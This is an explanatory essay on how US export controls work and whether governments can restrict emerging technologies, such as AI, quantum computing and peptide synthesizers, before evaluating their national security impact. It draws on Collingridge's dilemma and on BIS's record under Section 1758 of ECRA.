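# Whether export controls can govern technologies whose national security impact has not yet been evaluated

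## How export controls work

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission, called a licence, before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. Governments use export controls mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals. Most disputes are about dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, rather than weapons, which are easier to control. For example, a machine tool that shapes parts for airliners can also shape parts for fighter jets, but if a government blocks its export, the domestic manufacturer loses a sale.

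Three US departments share responsibility for export controls, according to Cremean's *AI Export Controls* (2025). The State Department licenses weapons and the Treasury runs sanctions. The Commerce Department handles dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues licences and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the legal basis for the EAR.

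Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, date the modern American system to 1940, when Congress let the President control exports of military equipment. In 1949, as relations with the Soviet Union worsened, Congress created a comprehensive peacetime system of export controls to protect the domestic economy, further foreign policy and guard national security. For nearly all of the period from 1994 to 2018, the governing statute had lapsed, and presidents kept the controls going under emergency powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) has no expiry date.

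### From an item to a licence

The EAR cover nearly every item in the United States and nearly every item of American origin, wherever it is now, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets their scope. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American content (25% of the value for most destinations) or were made using certain American technology or equipment. A box of pencils in an Ohio warehouse is therefore "subject to the EAR", but posting it to Lisbon does not necessarily require a licence. Whether an export needs a licence depends, according to the Bureau, on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

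An exporter checks an item's technical characteristics against the Commerce Control List. *Part 738*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains how to read it. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and each is divided into the same five groups: equipment, production and test equipment, materials, software, and technology, meaning technical knowledge. Each entry has a classification number that shows its category and group. In 3E001, the 3 stands for electronics and the E for technology. The 0 that follows marks national security as a reason for control, and the last digit is a serial number. BIS recognises fourteen reasons for control, including missile technology, nuclear proliferation, chemical and biological weapons, crime control and anti-terrorism, and several may apply to the same entry.

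The reason for control links an item to the destinations for which it needs a licence. BIS keeps a chart with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top, and an X in a cell means that the combination needs a licence. In BIS's own practice example, an exporter wants to send Chad an item worth $10,000, and the item's entry lists national security and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. The chart has an X for Chad under the relevant national security column and none under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence unless a standing exemption, called a licence exception, applies. One exception covers this item, but only for shipments worth up to $5,000. Another may apply, and the exporter has to read its conditions to find out.

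Whether exporters can use a licence exception often depends on the destination's country group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups* sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A includes members of the international control regimes and other favoured partners. Group D holds countries that raise a particular concern, such as missile proliferation, or that are under an American arms embargo. Group E is for states that the United States regards as supporters of terrorism or has put under a unilateral embargo. Placements change with diplomatic relations. In a July rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed the United Arab Emirates from two D groups, those for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, and added it to group A:5. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026), by the law firm Squire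 Patton Boggs, explains that this group gets the most generous licence exceptions. Exporters' obligations changed for the same goods because officials had revised their view of the country.

An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list is classified as EAR99, and most items fall into this category. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department office, describes EAR99 items as generally low-technology consumer goods that need no licence in most situations. The exceptions are sales to an embargoed country, to a customer of concern or for a prohibited use.

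EAR99 is a default, though, so an item can fall under it without anyone having examined it and found it harmless. A new technology that no entry describes, because the list's drafters didn't know about it, starts out in the same class as pencils unless BIS intervenes.

An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, and a department that receives it has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If it doesn't reply in that time, it is treated as having no objection. Fergusson and colleagues describe how disagreements can go up through three interagency bodies and then to the President. The steps before the President are supposed to finish within 90 days, although the time taken by some of them, such as a request for more information, doesn't count. If BIS refuses, it must state its legal grounds and say what changes would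 make it reconsider. Shipping without a required licence can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

### Knowledge as an export

Two of the list's five groups, software and technology, cover intangible items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technologies* page defines technology as the information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, or to install, maintain or repair it. This includes blueprints and an engineer's explanation over the telephone. Emailing a controlled drawing to Shenzhen is an export, just as shipping the machine is.

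Export controls also cover knowledge shared with foreigners inside the United States. If someone in the country releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there, BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. Someone can release technology by discussing it with the person or by letting them look at a controlled item closely enough to learn its technology. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

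Giving a foreign employee in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export. Intevac, a company in Santa Clara, California, employed a Russian engineer at its headquarters and gave him a login and password for a server. The server held drawings, blueprints and part numbers for a product used in making hard disk drives, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classified under 3E001, the entry explained above. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*, his access amounted to unlicensed exports to Russia between January and May 2007. Intevac discovered the problem and applied for a licence on 5 June, but it failed to shut off his access, and BIS counted three more releases while the application was pending. BIS granted the licence on 20 September. Intevac, which had reported itself, settled in 2014 for $115,000 without admitting or denying the charges,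 which also included one transfer to its Chinese subsidiary.

The government eventually approved the transfer involving the Russian engineer, but the earlier releases were still violations. A licence requirement obliges exporters to wait for a decision, even when the transfer would be approved. Deemed exports made up about 4% of the licence applications that BIS handled in 2019, according to Fergusson and colleagues, and 44% of the deemed export applications reviewed that year concerned Chinese nationals. Though few in number, they affect laboratories and engineering teams where people of many nationalities work on technologies still in development.

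Two exclusions keep much ordinary science outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The first covers published information, meaning unclassified technology or software that the public can get and share without restriction, for example through a library, an open conference or a public website. The second covers the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

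Both exclusions have limits. Encryption software can stay under control after publication, and so can computer files ready to run on a machine that makes gun frames. Controlled technology that a laboratory receives for its research is not excluded. If a company decides to keep its research results to itself, they lose the exclusion and become subject to the EAR. Outside these special cases, the exclusions depend on openness, not on how dangerous the knowledge might be, so a design that BIS would control on a company's server can fall outside the rules altogether once it is on the open internet.

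### Judging the item and judging the transaction

The Commerce Control List is a form of list-based control. It restricts items that the government has already judged important enough to control, such as certain kinds of lasers and chips above a set performance level. The restrictions apply whether or not the buyer is honest. A major advantage of this approach is that exporters can look up an item to see whether it is controlled.

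End-use and end-user controls, also known as catch-all controls, base the licence requirement on what the buyer will do with an item or who the buyer is, and they can cover items that are on no control list. The George H. W. Bush administration expanded them to keep ordinary commercial goods out of chemical, biological and missile programmes. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and organisations that exporters need a licence to supply with specified items.

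The case against Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, shows that an export control can depend on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) charged that the company sent or tried to send ion implanters from its Korean subsidiary to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC 56 times between November 2020 and July 2022. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List during that period, and it objected to the customer rather than the machines. They were classified as 3B991, where the 99 marks an item that the United States controls unilaterally for reasons such as anti-terrorism, and they were not controlled for national security. The goods were worth about $126 million. *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026), from the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the company settled for $252.5 million, which is almost exactly twice the value of the goods,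 the maximum civil fine under ECRA for transactions of this size.

Use-based control is attractive for a new technology because a government can restrict a sale to a missile programme without having decided anything about the item in general. But the government has to know about the missile programme, and in practice much of the responsibility for detecting it falls on the seller. Integra, which the Bureau of Industry and Security penalised for unlicensed shipments of EAR99 products to Russian customers, told the bureau it had believed that the products suited civil uses only. A seller may see no reason to suspect a buyer with a clean record and a plausible story.

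### Agreement between governments

A country that controls an item alone may do little more than shift the sale to a foreign competitor. Since 1969, Congress has required the government to consider foreign availability, the extent to which the restricted party can get an equivalent elsewhere. Foreign availability is also the main argument for joint controls, and most of the Commerce Control List follows U.S. commitments in four international regimes. Three of these cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and nuclear goods, respectively. The fourth, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies.

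Wassenaar replaced COCOM, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted trade with the Soviet bloc, and it is a looser body. Its 42 member states agree on common lists of items, and each applies its own national controls to them. The commitments are political, according to the WTO, so no member can take another to court over them, and no member can veto another's sale. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, before adding an item, members consider whether states outside the group can supply it, whether members can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. A technology that is still changing is hard to specify clearly and objectively.

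The Wassenaar Arrangement changes its control lists slowly because every decision needs consensus and changes must wait for a plenary meeting, held about once a year. *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, pointed out that Russia, as a member, could therefore obstruct new controls drawn up in response to its invasion of Ukraine. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has since reported that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists, and that a growing number of states, and the EU, adopted controls outside the arrangement instead. By late 2024 the United States and its allies were discussing a "Wassenaar minus one", as the trade journal WorldECR reported in *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024).

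The arrangement is still partly working, and its members agreed on further updates in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). But even if all 42 governments cooperated fully, each would still have to be persuaded that an item is worth restricting.

### A list needs reasons

Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identified three assumptions behind international cooperation on export controls: that governments can know whom to direct them against, can control the transfer of technology across borders, and can define the items. All three are reasonable for a nuclear reactor vessel. Its military significance has long been known, few firms can make one, and an engineer can specify what it is.

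A new technology strains all three, especially the last. Each entry on the Commerce Control List gives a reason for control, and officials cannot write a sensible entry until someone has identified that reason and worked out which version of the technology it applies to, and above what level of performance. When a technology is young, the people who might know are still finding out what it does, and many of them work for companies that are focused on civilian customers. Congress addressed this gap in Section 1758 of ECRA, which requires the government to identify and control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Officials can meet that requirement only if they can tell which technologies are essential, but they may have to decide what to do about a technology before they can tell.

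## The argument that a technology cannot be controlled before it is evaluated

In November 2018 BIS asked the public how it should identify the emerging technologies that Section 1758 orders the government to control. BIS explained that some technologies might be missing from the control lists because they were still emerging, and that "they have not yet been evaluated for their national security impacts". Evans (2019) saw this lack of evaluation as the central difficulty in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, a comment that Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) republished. Evans wrote that the uncertainties around new technologies make them "difficult if not impossible to govern from an export control perspective", yet BIS was asking for help in governing them that way.

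*Emerging Technologies and Trade Controls* (Rand, Boyce and Viski, 2020) and *Trading Emerging Technologies* (Jones, 2021) both quoted the passage in full. Whether the argument is right depends partly on what "evaluated" means, since the word covers several different inquiries.

### Four questions inside "evaluation"

Before restricting a technology, officials would like to know:

- what it can do;
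- who would use it, for what, and with what military effect;
- whether rivals can get it anyway;
- whether a control would work at an acceptable cost.

Engineers can often measure a technology's performance, such as how far a navigation sensor drifts in an hour. But its military effect depends on other people's plans, which laboratory tests cannot reveal. Someone has to survey foreign firms and universities to find out whether rivals can get the technology. Judging whether a control would work requires knowing the technology's physical form and who would lose sales.

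Whether export controls would work on a technology is a separate question from whether the technology matters to national security. The tests that Wassenaar members apply to a proposed entry, such as foreign supply and clear specification, mostly concern access and workability. A technology could pass all of them without being militarily important. Conversely, Evans imagined advisers who conclude that export controls can't usefully cover desktop machines for making DNA. The FBI might still worry about the machines and could use the advisers' reasoning to choose another remedy.

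For quantum computing, the questions about supply and enforcement had fairly good answers, but the question about military effect did not. In *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023) plotted five technologies by how feasible and how desirable it would be to control them. They judged that the United States could restrict quantum computers for a limited time, given its lead, the early stage of the research and the difficulty of getting key materials. Rand and colleagues had already mapped the industry and found that few companies made the hardware and that customers increasingly shared it over the internet, so a government could even restrict access by user or by application. But the 2023 paper identified no security risk clear enough to persuade companies and other interested parties that a restriction was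 worth the lost civilian benefits.

Gallagher and colleagues rated computer vision, software that interprets images, as desirable but not feasible to control, because Americans broadly agreed that repressive governments shouldn't use it for surveillance, but it was already on sale around the world. Of the five technologies, they rated only hypersonics as both feasible and desirable to control, and only to keep it from additional countries, because China and Russia already had it. They called the exact positions on the chart subjective and offered it as a way for people to identify where they disagree.

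### The argument in four premises

The argument against controlling a technology before evaluating it runs as follows.

1. A government is justified in controlling a technology only if it has found that the technology affects national security.
2. Nobody can make that finding for an emerging technology, because nobody yet knows its uses.
3. A control that officials draft without the finding will cover too much, cover too little or soon go out of date.
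4. By the time officials can make the finding, the technology has spread beyond their reach.

The conclusion is that export controls on emerging technologies come either too early to be well aimed or too late to matter.

The argument is largely about timing. A well-aimed control can make a difference only if it takes effect before rivals can do without the controlling countries' supply. According to the argument, rivals can always do without that supply by the time officials have learned enough to write a sensible control and brought it into force.

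Evans estimated that up to four years pass between identifying an emerging technology and getting other countries to adopt matching controls. Wassenaar's yearly cycle accounts for part of that delay, and the United States then took 8.5 months on average to write the changes into its own regulations. Unless a government acts alone in the meantime, rivals may still master a technology before it is controlled, even if officials understood it two years earlier.

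### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The argument has a well-known precursor in the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and still be able to change the technology. At an early stage, people can change it but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

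Collingridge's example was the motor car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time the damage was obvious, other technologies had developed around the car, and changing it meant changing them too.

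Collingridge was thinking of a society that wants to reshape a technology it will go on using. Officials who run export controls are usually content with the technology as it is and want to deny it to somebody else. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up afterwards. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on Collingridge's dilemma, treats this pattern as a qualified success. Acting late is much worse with export controls, because a licence requirement can't retrieve a design that a rival army already has.

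Acting early is somewhat easier for export controllers than for Collingridge's reformers, who have to foresee everything a technology will do to society. Export controllers only have to foresee whether certain foreign buyers would gain a military advantage from the technology, although those buyers may hide their intentions.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. He advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objected that nobody can tell which decisions those are without some forecast of the mistakes and their costs. In 1908, for example, nobody could have predicted either the air pollution to come or the cost of monitoring it. Applied to exports, Collingridge's advice seems to favour restricting early, since a government can lift a licence requirement but can't recall knowledge that has left the country. But Croy's objection still applies,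 because a company that loses its foreign customers during the restriction may not win them back, and officials can't easily estimate that loss in advance.

### Ignorance and leakage

Writers on export controls between 2018 and 2023 reached similar conclusions from different premises. Some stressed that governments don't yet understand the technology, and others stressed that governments couldn't keep it from spreading abroad even if they understood it.

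Jones, a fellow at the Stimson Center in Washington, wrote that we can "only speculate" about how emerging technology will affect national security, and so by definition we can't put it under export control. Jones thus required a finding about a technology's effect on security before it could be controlled, while claiming that nobody can make one. Whang (2021), in *Trade and Emerging Technologies*, included the same requirement in a definition of export controls, describing them as restrictions on technologies that a country has determined to be important to its security.

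Jones also had a practical reason. Officials traditionally started with a weapons system and worked back to the parts and know-how it required. The 2018 notice reversed the order, starting with fourteen broad fields, including biotechnology and robotics, and leaving officials to identify the weapons that might use them.

The practical point is stronger than the definitional one, because a government could require a licence for a technology it has not evaluated, even if "export control" were defined to cover only evaluated technologies.

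*Export Controls in the Age of AI* (Leung, Fischer and Dafoe, 2019) took it for granted that AI mattered to great-power rivalry, but questioned whether export controls could stop it from leaking abroad, and at what cost. It argued that a control works best when the countries imposing it dominate the market and when the item is large, tangible and has to leave through a port. Few components of AI met either condition; an algorithm, for example, fits on a thumb drive. The paper cited cryptography, which spread despite export controls that cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales during the 1990s.

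Their other precedent is weaker. They partly blamed a 1999 law that put communications satellites under munitions controls for a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. Most of that fall must have happened before the law could have had much effect.

Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) also relied on leakage. Flynn compared general-purpose AI software, a set of free online libraries, to a machine shop where anyone can build specialised tools. The companies that write the libraries want them to spread, so they would have little reason to help enforce a ban. Flynn thought that governments could control the specialised tools, such as surveillance software, and that existing rules already covered them. Flynn assumed that each trained system did one narrow job, which is no longer true of general-purpose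 AI models.

The Cambridge and Maryland papers draw on both ideas. Evans combined uncertainty with delay, and advised the United States to write formal definitions only for technologies it could be sure of keeping to itself until other countries had adopted the same controls. Rand and colleagues observed that the non-civilian uses of many technologies were still in development. CISSM's *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls* (2023), the full University of Maryland report behind the five-technology chart, says that some technologies are so new that controls would stifle research without improving security in the near term, and that others are already sold by too many companies to control. According to the report, by the time policymakers see the need for a control and win agreement to it, technical progress has often left it "outmoded, if not obsolete".

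Better testing and intelligence would largely answer Jones's version of the objection but would not help with Flynn's, because free software spreads just as fast after officials understand it as before.

### Acting on a risk

Governments often restrict technologies that they haven't finished evaluating. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that experiments combining DNA from different organisms could end in catastrophe. Others disagreed, and research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the danger. *Social Control of Technological Risks* compares this with a later American funding halt on experiments meant to make lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. Civil aviation and nuclear power also depend on redundant safeguards, which engineers adopted even though they couldn't reliably calculate the chance of a disaster.

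Export control has its own precedent for acting without a finding about the item. Evans notes that authorities used it in 2011 to stop the publication of research on avian influenza, though Evans would accept such use only as a last resort and for a very short time. Catch-all controls are a more routine example, since they don't require a finding either. Jones notes in a footnote that governments and industry found them difficult to operate and still preferred entries on a list. This inconvenience doesn't show that a control needs a finding.

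A defender of the argument can reply that precaution also requires a reason, and that the biologists had one because they could describe how a disaster might happen. The authorities also had unusual leverage over the biologists, because public money paid for much of the work and the researchers formed a small, close community. It is harder to make a company with customers in forty countries pause its work.

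Caution about national security can be a reason not to restrict a technology as well as a reason to restrict it. Leung and colleagues reported that more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States were foreign nationals. Deemed export rules that drove them away could strengthen the countries the rules were aimed at.

The argument still supports a modest requirement that officials be able to describe a risk and explain why a restriction would reduce it. Section 1758 requires a formal finding that a technology is essential to national security, a much stricter standard that Congress did not have to choose. Relaxing that standard doesn't refute the whole argument, because a justified control can still miss its target.

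### Knowing part of the answer early

A new technology is rarely a complete unknown. Croy pointed out that an observer in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. One reason, according to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, is that new technologies often do harm through old mechanisms. For example, chemists already understand what comes out of a new engine's exhaust.

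Similarly, in military technology, Wassenaar members agreed to control one kind of 3D printing equipment, which makes blades and vanes for gas turbine engines. Jones explains that they did so largely because it could replace production equipment already on the control list. They knew why turbine blades mattered, so they could apply that earlier finding to the new equipment. Agreement was harder where no such link existed, and proposals to control 3D printing equipment failed in the missile regime in 2014 and in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016.

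Evans recommended a more general version of this method, in which officials first list the capabilities that would worry them and then watch for any technology that provides one. Advanced navigation sensors are a good candidate for this approach. Rand and colleagues chose to study them partly because their military use was already clear.

From early knowledge of this kind, officials learn more about what a technology does than about what people will do with it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies two kinds of technology whose risks are especially hard to manage: those whose danger depends on how people respond to them, and those, such as AI, whose name covers a loose and changing set of methods.

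BIS had tried to work around the lack of evaluations by asking about potential. In its 2018 notice, it sought technologies with potential uses in weapons, intelligence collection or terrorism, or that could give the United States a military or intelligence advantage. Officials can establish potential early because it requires less proof, but the notice's fourteen fields included data analytics and logistics, where almost any advance might help an army. A control based on potential alone would cover far too much, which makes it harder to draft one with a suitable scope.

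The claim that a technology's effect on national security is unknown is weak for an improved version of something armies already use, but strong for a tool with thousands of possible uses.

### Drafting and redrafting

Officials can correct a badly drawn control. If they define an item by a narrow technical parameter, they can change the parameter later, for example as the technology improves. Evans cites a night-vision entry covering detector arrays of a certain material that respond to infrared wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. A manufacturer can check a product against those numbers. Computing power has since served as a similar measure for AI. For young technologies, Evans proposed sunset clauses, under which a control lapses unless officials review and renew it. Such clauses come close to the correctable decisions that Collingridge recommended.

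Finding the parameters is difficult. In 2004 Wassenaar members debated whether and how to list quantum cryptography, a way of sending encryption keys that in theory exposes any eavesdropper. At least three companies already claimed to sell such systems, yet the definition the members settled on contains no technical parameters. Evans says early texts tend to be vague because nobody knows yet which numbers matter, and because publishing the numbers that experts do know may amount to exporting the technology.

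Revision also takes time when other governments have to agree. In 2013 Wassenaar members adopted a British and French proposal to control "intrusion software", which can break into computers. The United States drafted rules to implement the control, but withdrew them after fierce objections from companies and went back to renegotiate. In 2017 the members agreed on narrower wording with broad exemptions, according to Jones. The first text was too broad, as one would expect if the argument is right, and correcting it took four years. That delay might be tolerable for a control on turbine blades, but software can change completely in that time.

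Controls can also be too narrow. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that legislators who tried to ban cloning and stem-cell research defined it so clumsily that later advances fell outside their definitions.

Controls imposed before a technology is evaluated are at real risk of being poorly targeted, but later controls have the same problem, so missing evaluations cannot be the only cause. Evans found that economics and politics shape every definition he examined on the Wassenaar dual-use list, including those for night vision, whose military value nobody doubted. Governments try to word entries so that they do not cover their own companies' products. Even if negotiators knew from an evaluation why an item matters to national security, they would still have to bargain over the text.

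### How fast technologies spread

Whether a technology spreads before officials understand it is an empirical question, and the answer varies widely. Some of what makes a technology work exists only as skill, which a rival cannot get by stealing drawings. Leung and colleagues cite two examples, the ability to integrate hardware and software and an experienced researcher's sense of where the next breakthrough may lie. CISSM adds that expensive facilities and difficult manufacturing keep the number of producers small even without export controls.

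Scarce inputs slow the spread further. Flynn recommended controlling the machines that make AI chips. American firms held 47% of the world market for chipmaking equipment, Japanese firms 30% and Dutch firms 17%. Flynn's example was a type of photolithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company built it, and that company produced a few dozen a year at $116 million each and couldn't keep up with demand. Leung and colleagues were sceptical about export controls but made an exception for chipmaking equipment. Nobody could copy such equipment quickly, so governments had time to decide what to do about it.

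A control can shorten that time, however, by giving its targets a reason to build their own version of the technology. When American export controls kept Intel's processors out of the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight, its builders switched to locally designed ones. TaihuLight was the world's fastest supercomputer for two years, and Flynn estimates that China's chip industry gained hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel lost. CISSM reports that American restrictions on space technology also encouraged India to develop its own industry.

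Controlling a scarce input has the further drawback of restricting harmless users of AI along with dangerous ones, because the same chipmaking machines serve both. A government that restricts those machines has accepted a broad control in order to have an enforceable one, and it still hasn't worked out which uses are dangerous.

Even with these qualifications, the claim that technologies always spread before they can be evaluated is the weakest premise on which the conclusion depends. The demand for a prior finding is easier to refute, but the conclusion does not depend on it. Without rapid spread, the argument fails, because a government could wait for the evidence and still act. Gallagher and colleagues judged that three of their five technologies, quantum computing, quantum sensing and advanced navigation, could still be controlled for a limited period. Officials who are unsure about those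 three can study them for a while without losing the option to control them.

The argument is much stronger for technologies that are almost entirely software, where the same researchers expected attempts to deny access to fail. Once someone releases a program, copying it costs almost nothing, and no shortage of machines or materials slows its spread while officials find out what it can do.

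## Evaluation before control: the American search for emerging technologies since 2018

If officials must understand a technology before they can target a control, they could study it first and restrict it only if the evidence supports a restriction. Congress adopted this approach in Section 1758, which requires a finding about national security before a new control. BIS has worked under the provision for eight years.

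### Reasons to study a technology first

Exporters can obey a rule only if they can tell what it covers. Hirschhorn, who ran BIS from 2010 to 2017, wrote in *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies* that a regulation that simply banned sending AI technology to China would fail that test, and that a workable one has to set out particular applications and technical parameters. Officials can't do that until people are using the technology in fairly specific ways. Vagueness is also a legal defect, because people who break an export control can go to prison and the Supreme Court wrote in 2019 that "a vague law is no law at all".

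Studying the market can also reveal that a control no longer achieves anything. Gonzalez and Koren's BIS slides, *Emerging Technology and Foreign Technology Analysis*, give the example of dry etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into chips. In 2015 BIS staff visited a Chinese company that made such machines and a chip factory that used a Chinese-made machine. BIS determined that comparable machines were available in sufficient quantity from foreign sources and dropped the national security control. In 2023 it imposed controls on newer machines that etch with atomic precision, because only Wassenaar members could supply them.

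Other governments want reasons before they restrict their own companies. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced four new controls in 2022, it quoted a senior official as saying that export controls "are most effective when multilaterally imposed". Partners may also lose patience with a system that keeps growing. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) found that COCOM's Cold War controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection. A government that can justify each control probably has a better chance of keeping its partners.

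Early restrictions may also discourage the research that produces new technology. Ezell and Foote (2019) point to the satellite controls of the late 1990s in *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy*, a report from the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). BIS surveyed the industry in 2014 and found that nearly a third of the affected American firms had changed their research spending to avoid developing controlled technologies. BIS was loosening the controls by then, but American firms' market share rose only from 41% in the early 2000s to 44% in 2016.

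### What Section 1758 asks officials to find

Section 1758 of ECRA orders the President to lead a regular process in which the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify "emerging and foundational technologies". The act defines neither term. Roughly, an emerging technology is still in development, while a foundational one is already in wide use but may deserve stricter control.

To qualify, a technology must be essential to national security, and the main control lists must not already cover it. As BIS's *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) explains, this leaves EAR99 items and items controlled only for a few reasons, such as anti-terrorism and crime control. Congress was asking officials to search EAR99, the default class for new technologies that nobody has examined.

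Many technologies are useful to an army without being essential to national security, and the statute contains no test for identifying the essential ones. BIS's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), the notice that opened the search, switched between "essential" and "important", although far more technologies are important than essential.

Officials must draw on public information, classified intelligence, advice from outside experts, and information from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign investments for security risks. They must also notify the public and allow time for comments. And they have to take three factors into account:

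- how the technology is developing in foreign countries;
- how export controls might affect its development in the United States;
- how well export controls would limit its spread abroad.

Of these factors, only foreign development bears on the danger. The other two, harm to American developers and success in limiting spread, are effects of the control. The statute thus explicitly covers foreign access and whether a control would work, but what the technology can do, and who would use it for what, matter to the finding only in judging whether the technology is "essential". Officials must consider likely users and uses later, when they decide how strict the control should be.

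Officials therefore have to predict the effects of a control before they have drafted it. They may also leave a dangerous technology off the list because a control would hurt American firms or do little to stop foreign ones, so a technology's absence from the list doesn't mean that they found it harmless.

Once officials identify a technology, the Commerce Department must control it, through interim measures if appropriate. At a minimum, it must require a licence for exports to any country under an American embargo, including an arms embargo. Ezell and Foote counted 21 countries under arms embargo, and China received more than 90% of American exports to the group in 2018. Identifying a technology therefore almost always means restricting its export to China. The statute lets the department exempt some transactions, such as the sale of a finished product that a company generally offers to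 its customers. These exceptions protect much ordinary trade, so the minimum rule applies mainly to transfers of know-how.

The Secretary of State must also propose each identified technology to the relevant international regime. If the regime hasn't listed it after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security warrants keeping the control unilaterally. The control doesn't lapse automatically, but the three-year test puts pressure on officials to justify a control that other governments have declined to adopt.

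### How an evaluation works

The outside experts sit on the Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee. Its main task, according to BIS's page *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee (ETTAC)*, is to identify as early as possible technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. The page lists six university researchers and four people from General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Qualcomm and Applied Materials. Industry members know the technology well, but some work for companies that new controls could affect.

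Congress wanted the committee to meet at least every 120 days. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof 2021), a staff paper for the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, reports that the committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020, 21 months after ECRA became law. According to Gonzalez and Koren, the committee's priorities for 2025 were advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, quantum and space technologies, and did not include AI.

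BIS chairs a steering committee that reviews candidate technologies. Its members ask how mature a technology is, what people use it for, and what military, intelligence or other harmful uses it might have. They also look at which American firms sell it, whether foreign firms can supply it, and whether a control would be workable. If a technology looks like a good candidate for control, a small group of officials evaluates it fully and drafts a proposed rule.

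The slides apply these questions to automated peptide synthesizers, machines that assemble short chains of amino acids. Many peptides, including some toxins, had been available only from living organisms, and direct synthesis could become a simpler and more reliable source. The United States already controlled toxins and related technology, but not this equipment. Firms in the United States, Britain and Sweden made synthesizers, so a control needed the cooperation of the British and Swedish governments. In December 2024 BIS restricted machines that are at least partly automated and can make a millimole or more of a peptide, a threshold that a manufacturer can check.

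Evaluation worked well here partly because the technology was already in commercial use. Several dozen small peptides were on sale as medicines, and the world market for peptide synthesis, including services, was worth around $780 million in 2023. Officials could study existing machines and customers, and they already knew why toxins were dangerous.

### What BIS has controlled

In its November 2018 notice, BIS listed fourteen categories of technology, with eleven examples under AI alone, from neural networks to expert systems. It allowed one month for comments and asked, among other things, how mature a technology should be before officials consider controlling it. Rafaelof counted 45 example technologies in the notice and 246 responses to it.

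The notice on foundational technologies followed in August 2020. It had no list of categories, but BIS mentioned chipmaking equipment, lasers, sensors and underwater systems as possible candidates. BIS also proposed looking at technologies that buyers had tried to obtain illegally, since such attempts may show that a foreign military depends on American supply. This method is useful for technologies already being traded, but it can't reveal much about one that nobody sells yet. BIS received 54 comments. By January 2024 it still had no foundational technology controls, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained.

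BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* lists the controls that BIS attributes to Section 1758, which numbered 47 by late November 2026, including one that had expired.

| Year | New controls | What they cover |
|---|---:|---|
| 2019 | 5 | Microwave transistors; software for recovering from an electromagnetic pulse; post-quantum encryption; underwater listening equipment; space launch equipment |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 precursor chemicals; chambers for growing biological material; six items including lithography software, digital forensic tools and sub-orbital craft; software for analysing geospatial images |
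| 2021 | 1 | Software for designing and building genetic sequences |
| 2022 | 4 | Two semiconductor materials; chip design software; combustion technology for gas turbines |
| 2023 | 4 | Marine toxins |
| 2024 | 1 | Automated peptide synthesizers |
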